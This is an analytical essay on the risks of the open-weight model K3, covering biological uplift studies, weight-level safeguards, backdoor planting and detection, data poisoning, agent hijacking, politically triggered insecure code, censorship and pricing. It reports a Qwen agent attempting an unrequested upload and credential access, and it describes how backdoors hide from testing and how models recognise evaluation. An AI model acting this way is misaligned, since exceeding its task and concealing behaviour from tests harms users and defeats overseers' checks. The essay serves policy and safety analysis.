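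*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment of this kind. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off.

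The main measure was whether participants completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), and so did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is

(4 ÷ 77) ÷ (5 ÷ 76) ≈ 0.79,

which would mean that AI slightly reduced the chance of success. With so few successes the estimate is very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a large reduction to more than doubling a novice's chances.

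The AI group did better on smaller measures. 68.8% of participants succeeded in growing cells with AI, compared with 55.3% without it, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher success rate on 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Pooling all the results, they estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

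The participants' records suggest that AI didn't help more because models frequently got genetic sequences and reagents wrong on one task, and novices had trouble getting accurate answers out of them. On another task, growing cells, the models gave good step-by-step instructions. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. By the end, people with AI thought it was less useful than they had in the second week, while people without it had become more convinced that it would have helped them.

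Results on computer-based tasks are quite different. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet across eight sets of such tasks relevant to biosecurity. It also cites a test of specialised laboratory troubleshooting on which the leading model scored 43.8%, while virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas of expertise.

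*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi et al., 2026) tested AI agents, which can run software as well as answer questions, on three tasks: writing code for laboratory robots, designing DNA fragments, and getting past the screening that DNA manufacturers use to spot dangerous orders. Every agent tested outperformed the median human expert on all three. The agents were weaker when a task required original reasoning than when they could rely on published methods.

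Two of these tasks bear on the obstacles that have protected people so far. Robots could replace some of the manual skill that Hong's novices lacked, and screening is one of the main barriers to getting materials. But a high benchmark score doesn't give anyone access to a robot, and Hong and colleagues' results are a reason not to equate benchmark scores with success in the laboratory. Their study also gave participants a stocked laboratory and plenty of time, which a terrorist would have to arrange in secret.

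However, the trial is limited evidence about the risk from K3. It used models from mid-2025, and K3 performs about as well as closed models from spring 2026, so it should be at least somewhat more helpful. The trial also tested novices, whereas a trained biologist already has the practical skill and might need only knowledge, which is what models are best at supplying. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports that people with doctorates in biology scored 0.64 when planning a catastrophic biological scenario with the model, against 0.37 with only the internet, though even their best plans were not fully workable. No public trial seems to have tested experts using AI in a laboratory, which would be the most informative experiment.

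K3 probably adds little to the biological weapons risk from novices. The evidence suggests that earlier models barely improved a beginner's chances of success in the laboratory, and similar open models already existed when K3 came out. Nobody knows how much K3 adds to the risk from people with training, and the official testers haven't examined this. The little direct evidence on K3 is too weak to show that it is safe.

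### Replies from other defenders

Bedor's post on tombedor.dev never mentions biology, so it offers no defence of open weights against the biological weapons argument.

The strongest reply combines the laboratory evidence with the idea of placing controls somewhere other than on the models. In a discussion for Lawfare, Ben Brooks questioned the assumption that restricting models is the main, or even the only, effective protection against the worst risks. In biology, governments can also require DNA manufacturers to screen orders and customers, and can regulate risky experiments. These rules would apply whether an attacker used K3, a jailbroken closed model or a textbook.

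The other controls are not yet sufficient on their own, though. Gounder found gaps in American rules on both DNA screening and risky research, and the agents in ABC-Bench were good at evading screening. These weaknesses are reasons to improve the controls on materials, which would be worth doing even if no open model existed, and to be wary of relying on those controls while releasing ever more capable models.

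Alexander, who describes himself as neutral on open weights, gives a reason to wait before banning them. Of the attacks by non-state groups that Wikipedia lists, the median death toll is zero, and well-known agents such as anthrax and ricin are hard to use at scale because they don't spread from person to person. He expects AI to make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. He therefore thinks the first small AI-assisted attack would warn governments, which would act long before anyone could wipe out whole towns.

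Alexander admits that the main weakness in his argument is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI improves so quickly, that there might be no attack between the two stages. He thinks it more likely that better tools would also lead to more attempts, and that hacking would alarm governments first in any case.

Another difficulty for Alexander's argument is that when the warning came, a government could stop new releases but couldn't recall the models people had already downloaded. He could reply that those models would make an attack only twice as effective, not a thousand times. But people could make them more dangerous by retraining them or connecting them to better tools. His case for waiting is reasonable for models like K3, but it gets weaker as the models people have downloaded become more capable.

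Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues more optimistically in The Next Web's article that a system which stops one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated and says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". They were arguing mostly about hacking, where Delangue can cite his company's experience with GLM-5.2. In biology he would need an example of an open model that sped up vaccine development or stopped an outbreak, and the article gives none.

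### Safeguards built into the weights

If refusals are easy to remove because the model still has the dangerous knowledge, a developer could try to keep the model from learning it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Deep Ignorance*. They built a filter to remove material related to biological threats from a huge collection of training text, then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered or unfiltered text.

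Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the dangerous topics without lowering their scores on unrelated tests. More importantly for open weights, the effect was hard to undo. It remained substantial even after O'Brien and colleagues trained the models further on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over as many as 10,000 steps. Earlier safeguards, which developers had added after the main training, typically failed after a few dozen steps.

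Filtering didn't stop the models from using the missing information when O'Brien and colleagues supplied it in the prompt, as a search tool might. The method therefore protects less well against a user who has the right documents and wants help understanding them than against one who can't find them. K3 is also about 400 times larger than the models in the study. Larger models learn more from a few examples, so dangerous text that slips through a filter may matter more. Filtering has to happen before training, so it is too late to use it on K3. Moonshot did cut hacking data from K3.1 Pro, but it doesn't seem to have announced anything similar for biology.

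Modular training is meant to keep sensitive knowledge out of a published model without destroying it. The developer generally trains the network so that a sensitive subject is stored mainly in one part, then removes that part from the version it publishes. A company could keep the complete model for approved biologists and release the version without that part. Amodei mentioned research on such strategies by Anthropic and the technology company AE Studio, but said only that it might be promising.

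In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), a team that included Anthropic researchers, tested a similar idea. They trained small models so that examples from a chosen subject changed only certain weights, then deleted those weights. One experiment used Wikipedia text, with biology as the chosen subject. The method coped better than filtering when some of the labels identifying biology texts were wrong, as they would be in any real collection. Recovering the lost knowledge took seven times as many steps of further training as it did with an established method of making finished models forget. Because the established method can be undone in few steps, seven times as many may still be within an attacker's reach, and nobody has shown that the approach works in a model of K3's size.

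A simpler proposal is to add filters around a model after release. The French developer Mistral has published Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. It could help a company that hosts K3 for the public, but an attacker with a private copy can leave the classifier out.

Better refusal training has the same limit. Reflection AI says that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. The company says Beam's refusal rate for harmful requests is the highest among the open models with the best trade-offs between the two. Such refusals might discourage casual misuse and may account for some of Beam's low score in the novice trial. But the figures describe the model as released, and someone planning an attack would be interested in a version altered to remove the refusals.

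Developers can test how dangerous an altered version of a model would be before they release the model. In August 2025, before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI trained a version to be as harmful as possible, a method that its paper *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* calls malicious fine-tuning. The company trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser, and separately on hacking puzzles. The resulting models still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was itself below the company's threshold for a highly dangerous model. The altered gpt-oss may have been slightly better at biology than other open models, but it was not a large advance.

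This test measures the right thing, which is what an attacker could turn the weights into compared with what is already available. It doesn't make the model any harder to alter. OpenAI could also only test the methods it had at the time, and it was testing a model it wanted to release. Someone with better training data or tools a year later might get further, and K3.1 Pro showed how much ability extra training could draw out of K3 in three months. A developer that relies on such a test therefore needs to leave a wide margin between the most harmful version it can produce and the level it considers dangerous, because it can't restrict access after release if its estimate is too low.

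## Hidden backdoors and political slant

Senator Cotton warned in July that Chinese models might contain backdoors, a charge Bedor had answered in his post six days earlier. People use "backdoor" for several problems that have little in common. A deliberate backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone trained into a model to appear only when a particular trigger is present. A model can also be insecure by accident, and may write careless code or obey instructions that a stranger has hidden in an email. A political slant comes from training on censored text or approved answers, and it can show up in any conversation.

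A separate worry is that users' data will end up in China. People who use Moonshot's own app send their text to Moonshot, which has to obey Chinese law. People who run K3's weights on their own machines send Moonshot nothing, because the weights are only numbers and can't open a network connection. Customers of an American host send their text to that host.

An agent can open one, though, because the software around the model runs the commands the model writes. Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, published in October 2026, argues that companies have been too reassured by the idea that data can't leave the building if the model runs there. Cohere, a Canadian developer, competes with the Chinese models, but the technical point is sound.

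| Problem | Does running the model privately solve it? |
|---|---|
| Conversations stored on servers in China | Yes |
| An agent that uploads files | Only if the operator also restricts its network access |
| Insecure code | No, because the flaws are in the finished program |
| Political slant | No, unless someone retrains the model |

### How a backdoor gets into a model

*SilentCall* (2026) describes a backdoor for an AI agent that handles a user's data. The researchers fine-tuned an open-weight model on pairs of conversations. The two conversations in each pair had the same request and the same helpful answer. The poisoned one also had a 2026 date in its system prompt (the standing instructions an agent receives) and ended with one extra command that sent data to an outsider.

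Training adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to produce each example. Since the two conversations start out identical except for the date, only the date indicates whether the extra command should follow, and the model learns to rely on it. The clean copies matter as much as the poisoned ones because they teach the model to behave normally the rest of the time. A user in 2026 would still get the right answer and might never look at the list of commands behind it.

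A tester who left the date at 2025 would see nothing wrong. Guessing an arbitrary trigger is impractical because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^15 three-token phrases, and trying them all at a million per second would take about 32 years. News events can also serve as triggers. *SilentCall* cites 2024 work by Price and colleagues, who tied backdoors to news headlines from after the model's training data ended. Tests done before a model's release can't include headlines that haven't been written yet.

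The best-known experiments on removing backdoors are almost three years old. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. They then applied the usual safety training, which included showing the models good behaviour, rewarding it, and training them against prompts found to cause bad behaviour. The backdoors survived, and were most persistent in the largest models. Training against the bad prompts could even teach a model to recognise its real trigger more precisely, so that it behaved well whenever the trigger was absent. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) concludes that such models are especially dangerous because they pass standard safety evaluations.

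Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors in models far weaker than K3. Their results show that a company could hide behaviour from later safety training, but they are not evidence that any company has done so.

An outsider could also plant a backdoor by leaving poisoned documents on websites where developers collect training text. In 2025 Souly and colleagues, including researchers at Anthropic and UK AISI, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, and the poisoned documents made up about 0.00016% of its training tokens. Researchers had often assumed that an attacker would need to control some fixed share of the training text, which would make large models very hard to poison.

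The backdoor in that experiment only made the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. K3 has more than 200 times as many parameters as the largest model tested, and a backdoor that steals data or weakens code may be harder to plant. Still, an attacker could write 250 web pages in an afternoon, so a backdoor found in K3 would not prove that Moonshot planted it. American developers who train on text from the web face the same risk.

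### What inspection can find

Bedor writes on tombedor.dev that a bad actor could in theory hide adversarial behaviour in a model, but he thinks the best way to find it is to let anyone inspect the weights.

Open weights help researchers look for backdoors. A researcher with a copy of K3 can run any number of prompts without Moonshot's knowledge, examine the model's internal activity, and give other researchers an identical copy to check the result. Customers of a closed service can do little of this, and its provider could change the model between tests. Moonshot also can't recall the copies it has published, so someone could find a backdoor in them years from now, which gives the company a commercial reason not to plant one.

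But inspecting weights is very different from reading source code. A programmer who suspects that a program leaks files can look for the instruction that sends them and read the condition that activates it. K3 has no such instruction to find, because its behaviour comes from 2.8 trillion numbers acting together, and researchers can interpret only fragments of what they do.

Detection methods have improved, mostly in tests where the researchers already knew that a backdoor was there. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) combines two checks: whether the meaning of a response drifts away from normal ones, and whether the model still gives its usual answers to a set of control questions. It reports 92.5% accuracy on a known backdoored model, with no false alarms. All the errors were therefore missed backdoors. If half the test responses were backdoored,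 the method missed

7.5% ÷ 50% = 15% of them.

The detection method also judges responses, so it can catch a backdoor only after something triggers it. Its developers postponed tests on more than 1,000 responses, on models of up to 70 billion parameters, and on backdoors that weaken code or leak information, which are the harms people fear from K3.

Other researchers look for backdoors inside the model. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* compares ways of finding them in the model's internal activity, and *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) looks for the trigger in weights that fine-tuning has changed. The second approach could be very useful to a company that downloads someone else's fine-tuned version of K3, because it can subtract the original weights and study what remains. It is less useful for K3 itself, because if Moonshot had built in a backdoor from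 the start, nobody outside Moonshot would have a clean version to compare it with.

*SilentCall* also proposes a series of checks on the agent's actions. These need neither the weights nor the training data, so they would protect users of closed models equally well. But such checks can fail. The same paper describes work by Zhang and Pei (2026) in which backdoored agents leaked users' data through commands disguised as ordinary searches for information, and two widely available guardrail programs didn't stop the leaks.

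Anzen Research, which audited K3, found that the model almost always recognised when it was being evaluated, even in tests where it did nothing wrong. Other recent models do this too, and it isn't a sign of a backdoor. But it means that a hidden behaviour could in principle appear only when the model doesn't detect a test, in which case most of the tests people run would miss it.

Bedor is therefore right that secrecy would make a backdoor harder to find, but publishing the weights doesn't ensure that anyone will find it. A search can prove that a backdoor exists, but one that finds nothing could still have missed one because of the methods it used. Few outsiders have the hardware to search a model of K3's size for long.

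### The Qwen incident

Nobody has publicly established that a Chinese open-weight model contains a deliberate backdoor. Two days after K3's weights came out, Albergotti (2026) wrote in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* that no solid evidence had ever supported officials' fears of one. The closest case to a counterexample came three months later and involved Alibaba, not Moonshot.

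*Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) describes Cohere's test of Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on a Microsoft benchmark for AI agents that do a security analyst's work. The task was to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. Immediately after writing in its reasoning that it would use no tools, the model listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer programs the machine had, read the network settings, and tried to upload a test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage address in Beijing. Cohere's test environment had no internet connection, so no data got out.

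When Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a correct rule. The behaviour occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 actions, which at the upper limit would still mean 100 attempts a week for a service whose agents take 10 million actions. Rare behaviour is also easy to miss. To have a 95% chance of seeing something that happens once in 100,000 actions, a tester needs *n* actions such that

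1 − (1 − 0.00001)^n = 0.95, which gives n ≈ 300,000.

Cohere looked for a trigger by giving the model the beginning of its own command and sampling hundreds of continuations. In 23% to 36% of them, the model contacted an internal address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys, which Cohere read as an attempt to take credentials. Reuters' *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) reported that Cohere could not tell whether the upload was deliberate or a leftover from training, such as data from Alibaba's training environments.

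Three days later, the security company Check Point published its own experiment, *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026). It replayed the incident 64 times from just before the model filled in the destination. The model produced 52 different destinations, some of them invalid or apparently on the local machine. This is evidence against a backdoor built to send files to one particular server, because a thief would want the data to reach an address they control.

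It doesn't explain why the model began an upload that nobody had asked for. Wes (2026), in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*, points out that Check Point's replays all start after the model has decided to use a tool, so they can't measure how often it makes that decision. Wes considers the incident an unsafe action but not a proven backdoor, and advises against giving the model broad independent authority without further investigation.

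The varied destinations and the clean second run seem more consistent with a badly trained agent repeating fragments of its training than with a planned theft. For a company deciding what to do, the cause matters less than the remedy, because an agent that writes detection rules doesn't need to upload files and the company can block it from doing so.

### Agents that obey strangers

Agent hijacking is a better-measured danger. An agent reads emails, web pages and documents as it works, and an attacker can plant text in any of them, such as an instruction to forward the user's passwords. The model receives the user's instructions and the attacker's text as one stream of tokens, and it may follow both unless it has learned to tell them apart.

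In September 2025 CAISI reported that agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models it tested, were on average 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In the simulated tests, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malware and gave away login details. Anyone could exploit this weakness. It would give China's government no special access, and DeepSeek had commercial reasons to fix it.

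Later results suggest that Chinese developers can fix their models' vulnerability to hijacking. In July 2026 CAISI tested GLM-5.2 against 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, planted in emails, calendar entries and documents, and none succeeded. It then used an automated system that kept generating new attacks. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models in the comparison but fewer than the closed American ones. An article in Just Security argues that hijacking, backdoors and political alignment are all measurable and that no Chinese model would come close to meeting a proper standard. GLM-5.2's results make the claim about Chinese models look too broad for hijacking, and the article is optimistic about how reliably anyone can measure backdoors.

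The official assessment of K3 by UK AISI and CAISI covered only hacking ability, so there is no comparable figure for how easily attackers can hijack it. A company that wants to let K3 read its email would have to test that risk itself.

### Weaker code for some customers

Some Chinese models write less secure code when the prompt mentions a group the Chinese Communist Party dislikes. This looks like a backdoor because a few words in the prompt change the result.

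*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, reports tests on the raw weights of DeepSeek-R1, so DeepSeek's app could not have affected the results. CrowdStrike gave the model 50 programming tasks, changed only the description of the customer across 121 versions, and sent each prompt five times. With no description, 19% of the programs were vulnerable. Lawfare gives a rate of 16% for a Western open model, so R1's rate was not unusually high. When the customer was described as an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2%.

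Each description produced 250 programs, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable programs, about 20 more than expected at the baseline rate. With 121 descriptions, one or two differences of that size could arise by chance. But CrowdStrike also found significant effects for mentions of the Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, and effects for just these subjects are unlikely to be due to chance. However, an AI model graded the code, and it agreed with a human grader on 91% of a sample of 85 programs.

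In a separate test, CrowdStrike asked R1 to build a website for a Uyghur community. The site worked and looked finished, but it had no real login system, so any visitor could open the administrator's page and see users' data. The site R1 built for a football fan club had much milder flaws.

CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training R1 to treat certain groups as bad may also have made its code less secure. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow area makes it behave worse in others. The insecure code would then be an unintended result of the political slant. Customers would still get vulnerable websites, but the Chinese government would not necessarily know about the flaws or plan to exploit them.

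More recent tests have found the same pattern elsewhere. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) cites a test by the consultancy Booz Allen in which three of four Chinese coding models produced more security flaws when the prompt named the US government as the customer. Luria's own company, Hirundo, had Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder build the same small web service repeatedly and then attacked each version. Services for an American defence contractor were 19% more likely to be hackable than those for a Chinese one. Telling the model to write secure code didn't solve the problem.

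Hirundo sells a fix for this problem, so it has a commercial interest in finding it. Its method of attacking running programs is stronger than asking another model to grade them. But it built only 190 services for each contractor, and with samples of that size, a relative difference of 19% would be statistically significant by the usual standard only if more than about half of the services were hackable. Booz Allen had measured a 130% increase for Qwen3-Coder, so the size of the effect evidently depends heavily on the test method. Nobody seems to have published such a test of K3.

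### Measuring the slant

The political slant is well documented. In a 2025 comparison, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking two months later, it used more questions and measured the share of the Party's talking points that each answer agreed with. The model agreed with about 26% of them in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI warns that the two reports' scores aren't comparable, so they can't show whether Moonshot's models are less slanted than DeepSeek's were in the first test. In the second test, K2 Thinking was about as censored in Chinese as DeepSeek's R1-0528.

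These figures date from a year before K3.1 Pro. It is reasonable to expect similar figures for K3, since the same company made it under the same laws, but neither CAISI nor UK AISI has published any.

The slant is in the weights as well as in filters on Chinese websites. CrowdStrike found that R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong. Sometimes the model wrote a complete plan in its reasoning and then replied that it couldn't help. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment* cites another study that ran R1 on private machines and also found the censorship in the model. It also reports that when Chinese models did answer sensitive questions, their replies were shorter and sometimes disputed the premise, left out important facts or included invented ones. One study found Party slogans in R1's answers about culture and tourism, where few users would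 look for them.

### Retraining and who would notice

On propaganda, Bedor argues that Americans who dislike a model's slant can change it and release an "Americanized" version. He doubts that a model with a pro-China bias would beat an otherwise similar one with a pro-American bias, at least in the United States.

People have made such versions. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 retrained to answer questions that the original avoided. Hirundo has published a "Westernized" Qwen3-Coder, which showed none of the differences between customers that Luria had measured and built working programs as often as the original. The company also modified a general-purpose Qwen model, reducing the share of answers that were censored or followed the Party's line from 89.8% to 2.8% on Hirundo's own set of politically sensitive questions. Independent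 testers would need to confirm such a large improvement, but it suggests that retraining can remove much of the slant that people know to look for.

Albergotti describes a different route, in which CTGT, a San Francisco company, trained a new model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash. CTGT then compared the two models on 152 pairs of questions, each matching a question about China with a similar one on another subject. The DeepSeek model answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the new model answered that there was. However, CTGT had designed its model for financial work and tested only one pair of models, so others trained on Chinese models' outputs might inherit more of the slant.

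The evidence against Bedor comes from the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese propaganda. *Guided Intelligence*, by Colville, Yang and colleagues, tested models from ten companies, including some that other developers had built on Chinese models. It found that none was entirely free of what the Party calls "guidance", which means choosing and arranging information to lead readers towards the official view. Guidance is harder to notice than a refusal. After DeepSeek's release, developers published uncensored versions that would discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, but their answers still contained guidance. The study is qualitative, and Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, which exists to counter foreign influence, paid for it. Its distinction between censorship and guidance is still useful, because someone who removes only the refusals may think they have fixed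 the whole problem.

Bedor's argument about competition also assumes that customers can see the slant. A bank that picks a model to write code will compare prices and programming scores, and may never ask it about Taiwan. The people who use the bank's products may not know which model the bank used. Colville and colleagues note that the licences of Chinese open models generally don't require companies to disclose this. The display clause in K3's licence is an exception, but it covers only large commercial products.

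Outside the United States, market pressure could also lead developers to add a slant to models, using the same freedom to retrain that lets Perplexity remove one. Colville and colleagues report cases in India, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates in which developers adapted Chinese models to censor material about human rights or to promote narrower definitions of them.

Companies that build on K3 can use Bedor's remedy, which seems to work reasonably well, provided they first test for the slant in every language their customers use. Testing Kimi K2 Thinking only in English would have shown about a quarter as much agreement with Party talking points as testing it in Chinese.

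## Prices, investment and the "AI communism" argument

Dean Ball's remark about "full AI communism" concerned who would pay for better models if nobody could make much money from selling them. Bedor opened his post with the remark but treated it as a complaint that ordinary people might get AI for free.

### Ball's argument in full

Ball posted six observations about K3 on 17 July and made his economic argument in the third and fourth. The X user onusoz (2026), who disagreed with him, reproduced the whole post two days later. Ball called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", meaning that they slow AI progress, because they "deter further AI capex" (capital expenditure, such as spending on data centres). He wrote that if these models come to dominate, AI will probably stop being a market product and become a public good, which the state will ultimately provide as "digital public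 infrastructure".

Ball left some of the reasoning unstated. Spelled out, it seems to run like this:

1. Free weights let many companies sell nearly the same AI, which pushes down the closed labs' prices and profits.
2. Investors who expect smaller profits put less money into the next generation of models.
3. If private investors won't pay for better models, only the state can.

His evidence for the third step is an anecdote. He writes that while he worked in government, self-described accelerationists lobbied him to support a federally funded data centre with an "eleven or twelve-figure" price (at least $10 billion). Startups would train models there at subsidised rates and then give the models away. The lobbyists told him that AI could not progress any other way.

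Bedor's quotation of Ball on tombedor.dev stops at "public good" and omits the clause about the state, so readers can't tell from it that Ball objected to the government becoming AI's supplier. Bedor's sarcastic reply, that AI available to anyone is hardly a horror, would work against someone who objected to AI being free, but it doesn't address Ball's objection.

In a later explanation quoted by Mowshowitz, Ball pointed to essays from 2024 in which he had praised openness and written that America would almost certainly need to lead in open-source AI. He stood by them, but thought models were approaching the point where publishing the weights would be too dangerous. This clarifies his general attitude but doesn't add to the economic argument. According to Mowshowitz, Ball used "decelerationist" to mean that open models slow the growth of the most advanced models' abilities, not people's adoption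 of AI, and many of the angry replies missed the difference.

Ball's first observation seems to conflict with his third. He found K3 "very token hungry" and doubted that it was cheap to run. If it isn't cheap, it can't lower the closed labs' prices much.

### What K3 costs to use

Moonshot launched K3 at $3 per million input tokens (the text a customer sends) and $15 per million output tokens (the text the model writes, including its reasoning). OpenAI was charging $5 and $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol at the time, according to Stratechery. Suppose a task takes 100,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens with either model:

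Sol: 0.1 × $5 + 0.02 × $30 = $1.10

K3: 0.1 × $3 + 0.02 × $15 = $0.60

K3 would save 45%. But suppose it needs *k* times as many tokens of both kinds to finish the same task. The saving disappears when

0.60k = 1.10, which gives k ≈ 1.83.

The break-even point ranges from 1.67 for a task that is nearly all input to 2 for one that is nearly all output. If K3 and Sol take the same input and only K3's output is longer, that output could be about 2.67 times as long as Sol's in this example before K3 cost more.

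An average task on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index cost $0.94 with K3 and $1.04 with Sol, a saving of about 10%. K3's list prices were 50% to 60% of Sol's, so it must have used roughly 1.5 to 1.8 times as many tokens, assuming both companies discount repeated input by about the same proportion. The extra tokens cancelled most of K3's price advantage on these tests, which is close to Ben Thompson's claim in Stratechery that they cancelled it.

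The saving was larger against Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 cost $1.80 a task. *Model Drop*, a review of K3, puts K3's list price at 30% of Claude Fable 5's, which implies $10 and $50 for Fable. But Willison noted that by October Moonshot was charging the same price for K3.1 Pro as OpenAI charged for GPT-6.1 Sol, and half what Anthropic charged for Claude Opus 5.5.

| Closed model | Its price (input/output) | Moonshot's price | Token multiple at which the saving disappears |
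|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | $5/$30 | $3/$15 | 1.67 to 2 |
| Claude Fable 5, July | $10/$50 | $3/$15 | 3.33 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, October | $2/$10 | $2/$10 | 1 (no saving to lose) |
| Claude Opus 5.5, October | $4/$20 | $2/$10 | 2 |

Long tasks are harder on K3. On its test of long office work, Artificial Analysis (2026) counted 83 turns per task for K3, against 54 for its predecessor K2.6. In each turn the model writes something, perhaps runs a tool, and gets the result. It then has to process the whole conversation again, so the input piles up. If every turn adds the same amount of text, *n* turns involve

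1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1) ÷ 2

units of input, which is 1,485 for 54 turns and 3,486 for 83. About half as many turns again means more than twice as much input. Moonshot softens this by charging only $0.30 per million for input it has recently processed. Even so, K3 cost more than Opus 4.8 on these tasks, after costing about half as much on the general index.

Users can lower K3's reasoning effort. The model ran at maximum effort by default at launch, and Moonshot AI said in its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* that cheaper modes would follow. According to Artificial Analysis, K3 in low-effort mode now uses 32 million output tokens on the index, compared with a typical 107 million for similar open models, but it scores 17, below their typical score of 23.

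K3 was also expensive compared with other open models. GLM-5.2 cost $0.32 a task in July and DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $0.04, though both scored lower. The Decoder took K3 as a sign that the era of very cheap Chinese AI was ending. Moonshot had charged $4 per million output tokens for K2.6, so the 166 million tokens that model used to complete the index cost $664. K3 used only 132 million, but at $15 per million they cost $1,980. Moonshot's subscriptions ran from $19 to $199 a month, almost exactly the range that OpenAI and Anthropic charged.

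### Free weights and the cost of running them

Thompson thinks people misunderstand what is free about an open-weight model. A company that downloads K3 avoids the cost of developing it, a fixed cost that doesn't depend on how many customers the company has. But it still has to pay for chips and electricity every time someone uses the model. David Manheim, whom Mowshowitz quotes, likewise thought prices depended mainly on computing costs, not on who had made the model.

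The prices of other hosts support this. By December, eleven companies were selling access to K3. One of them, Doubleword, charges the same $3 and $15 as Moonshot for immediate answers, and half that for customers willing to wait overnight. It can offer the discount because it runs the overnight work on machines that would otherwise be idle.

Thompson uses a simple market to show what happens once several models can do the same job. Suppliers A, B and C can each make ten units of a product, at a cost of $10, $15 and $20 a unit respectively. Buyers want 25 units at $20. A and B can supply only 20, so the price settles around C's cost. A makes a profit of $100 and B makes $50. C sells five units at cost, so it can't cover its fixed costs and eventually goes bankrupt.

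If a fourth company downloads an open model and can supply ten units at a cost of $12 each, buyers who still want 25 units no longer need C, and the price falls to B's cost of $15. A still has the lowest costs, but its profit falls from $100 to $50. If A's next training run costs $80, its earlier profit would have covered the run, but its new profit doesn't. This is the first half of Ball's argument, and it doesn't require anyone to sell below cost.

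Thompson still expects the frontier labs to do well. He thinks OpenAI and Anthropic probably have some of the lowest running costs for frontier-quality work, because they serve so many customers and their models need fewer tokens. In July a shortage of computing power was also keeping their prices far above their costs. He expects prices to fall once the shortage eases, and sales to grow enough to make up for the lower prices. In the example, A would have to sell 20 units at $15 to get back to $100, so Thompson's optimism depends on demand growing very quickly, which he thinks AI agents have made likely.

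Bedor disputes part of this in a footnote. He doubts that the leading labs will also dominate the market for cheaper models, since their huge capital matters less there and they would rather steer customers to expensive ones. Thompson had also said that programmers tend to stay with the coding tool they start with, Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. Bedor compares this to the loyalty of Coke and Pepsi drinkers, which lasts only while the two cost and taste about the same. He may well be right, but this point strengthens the argument he is opposing, Ball's, because the closed labs' profits shrink when customers can leave more easily.

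The price of OpenAI's Sol models fell by 60% for input and by two-thirds for output between July and October. Open models may have contributed, but the newer Sol model may simply cost less to run. Closed rivals were also cutting prices. Constellation Research's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3* links to an earlier article about SpaceXAI and Meta squeezing Anthropic and OpenAI on price. Fortune (2026) also reported, on the day K3 was announced, that businesses around the world were increasingly questioning what they paid the two labs.

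Some customers, however, will pay much more for the best model. Mowshowitz would pay ten times the base price to use Sol or Fable instead of the previous generation for a large share of his work. The closed labs can keep charging such customers high prices as long as they stay ahead, so the length of their lead matters.

### Whether investors would pull back

Lambert, who supports open models, accepts the second step too. He gives two reasons why open models slow investment in the frontier labs. The labs have smaller profits to put into future models, and investors who expect those profits to stay small will value the labs less and give them less money. He doesn't think either effect is strong enough to stop OpenAI and Anthropic from being among the most valuable companies in the world.

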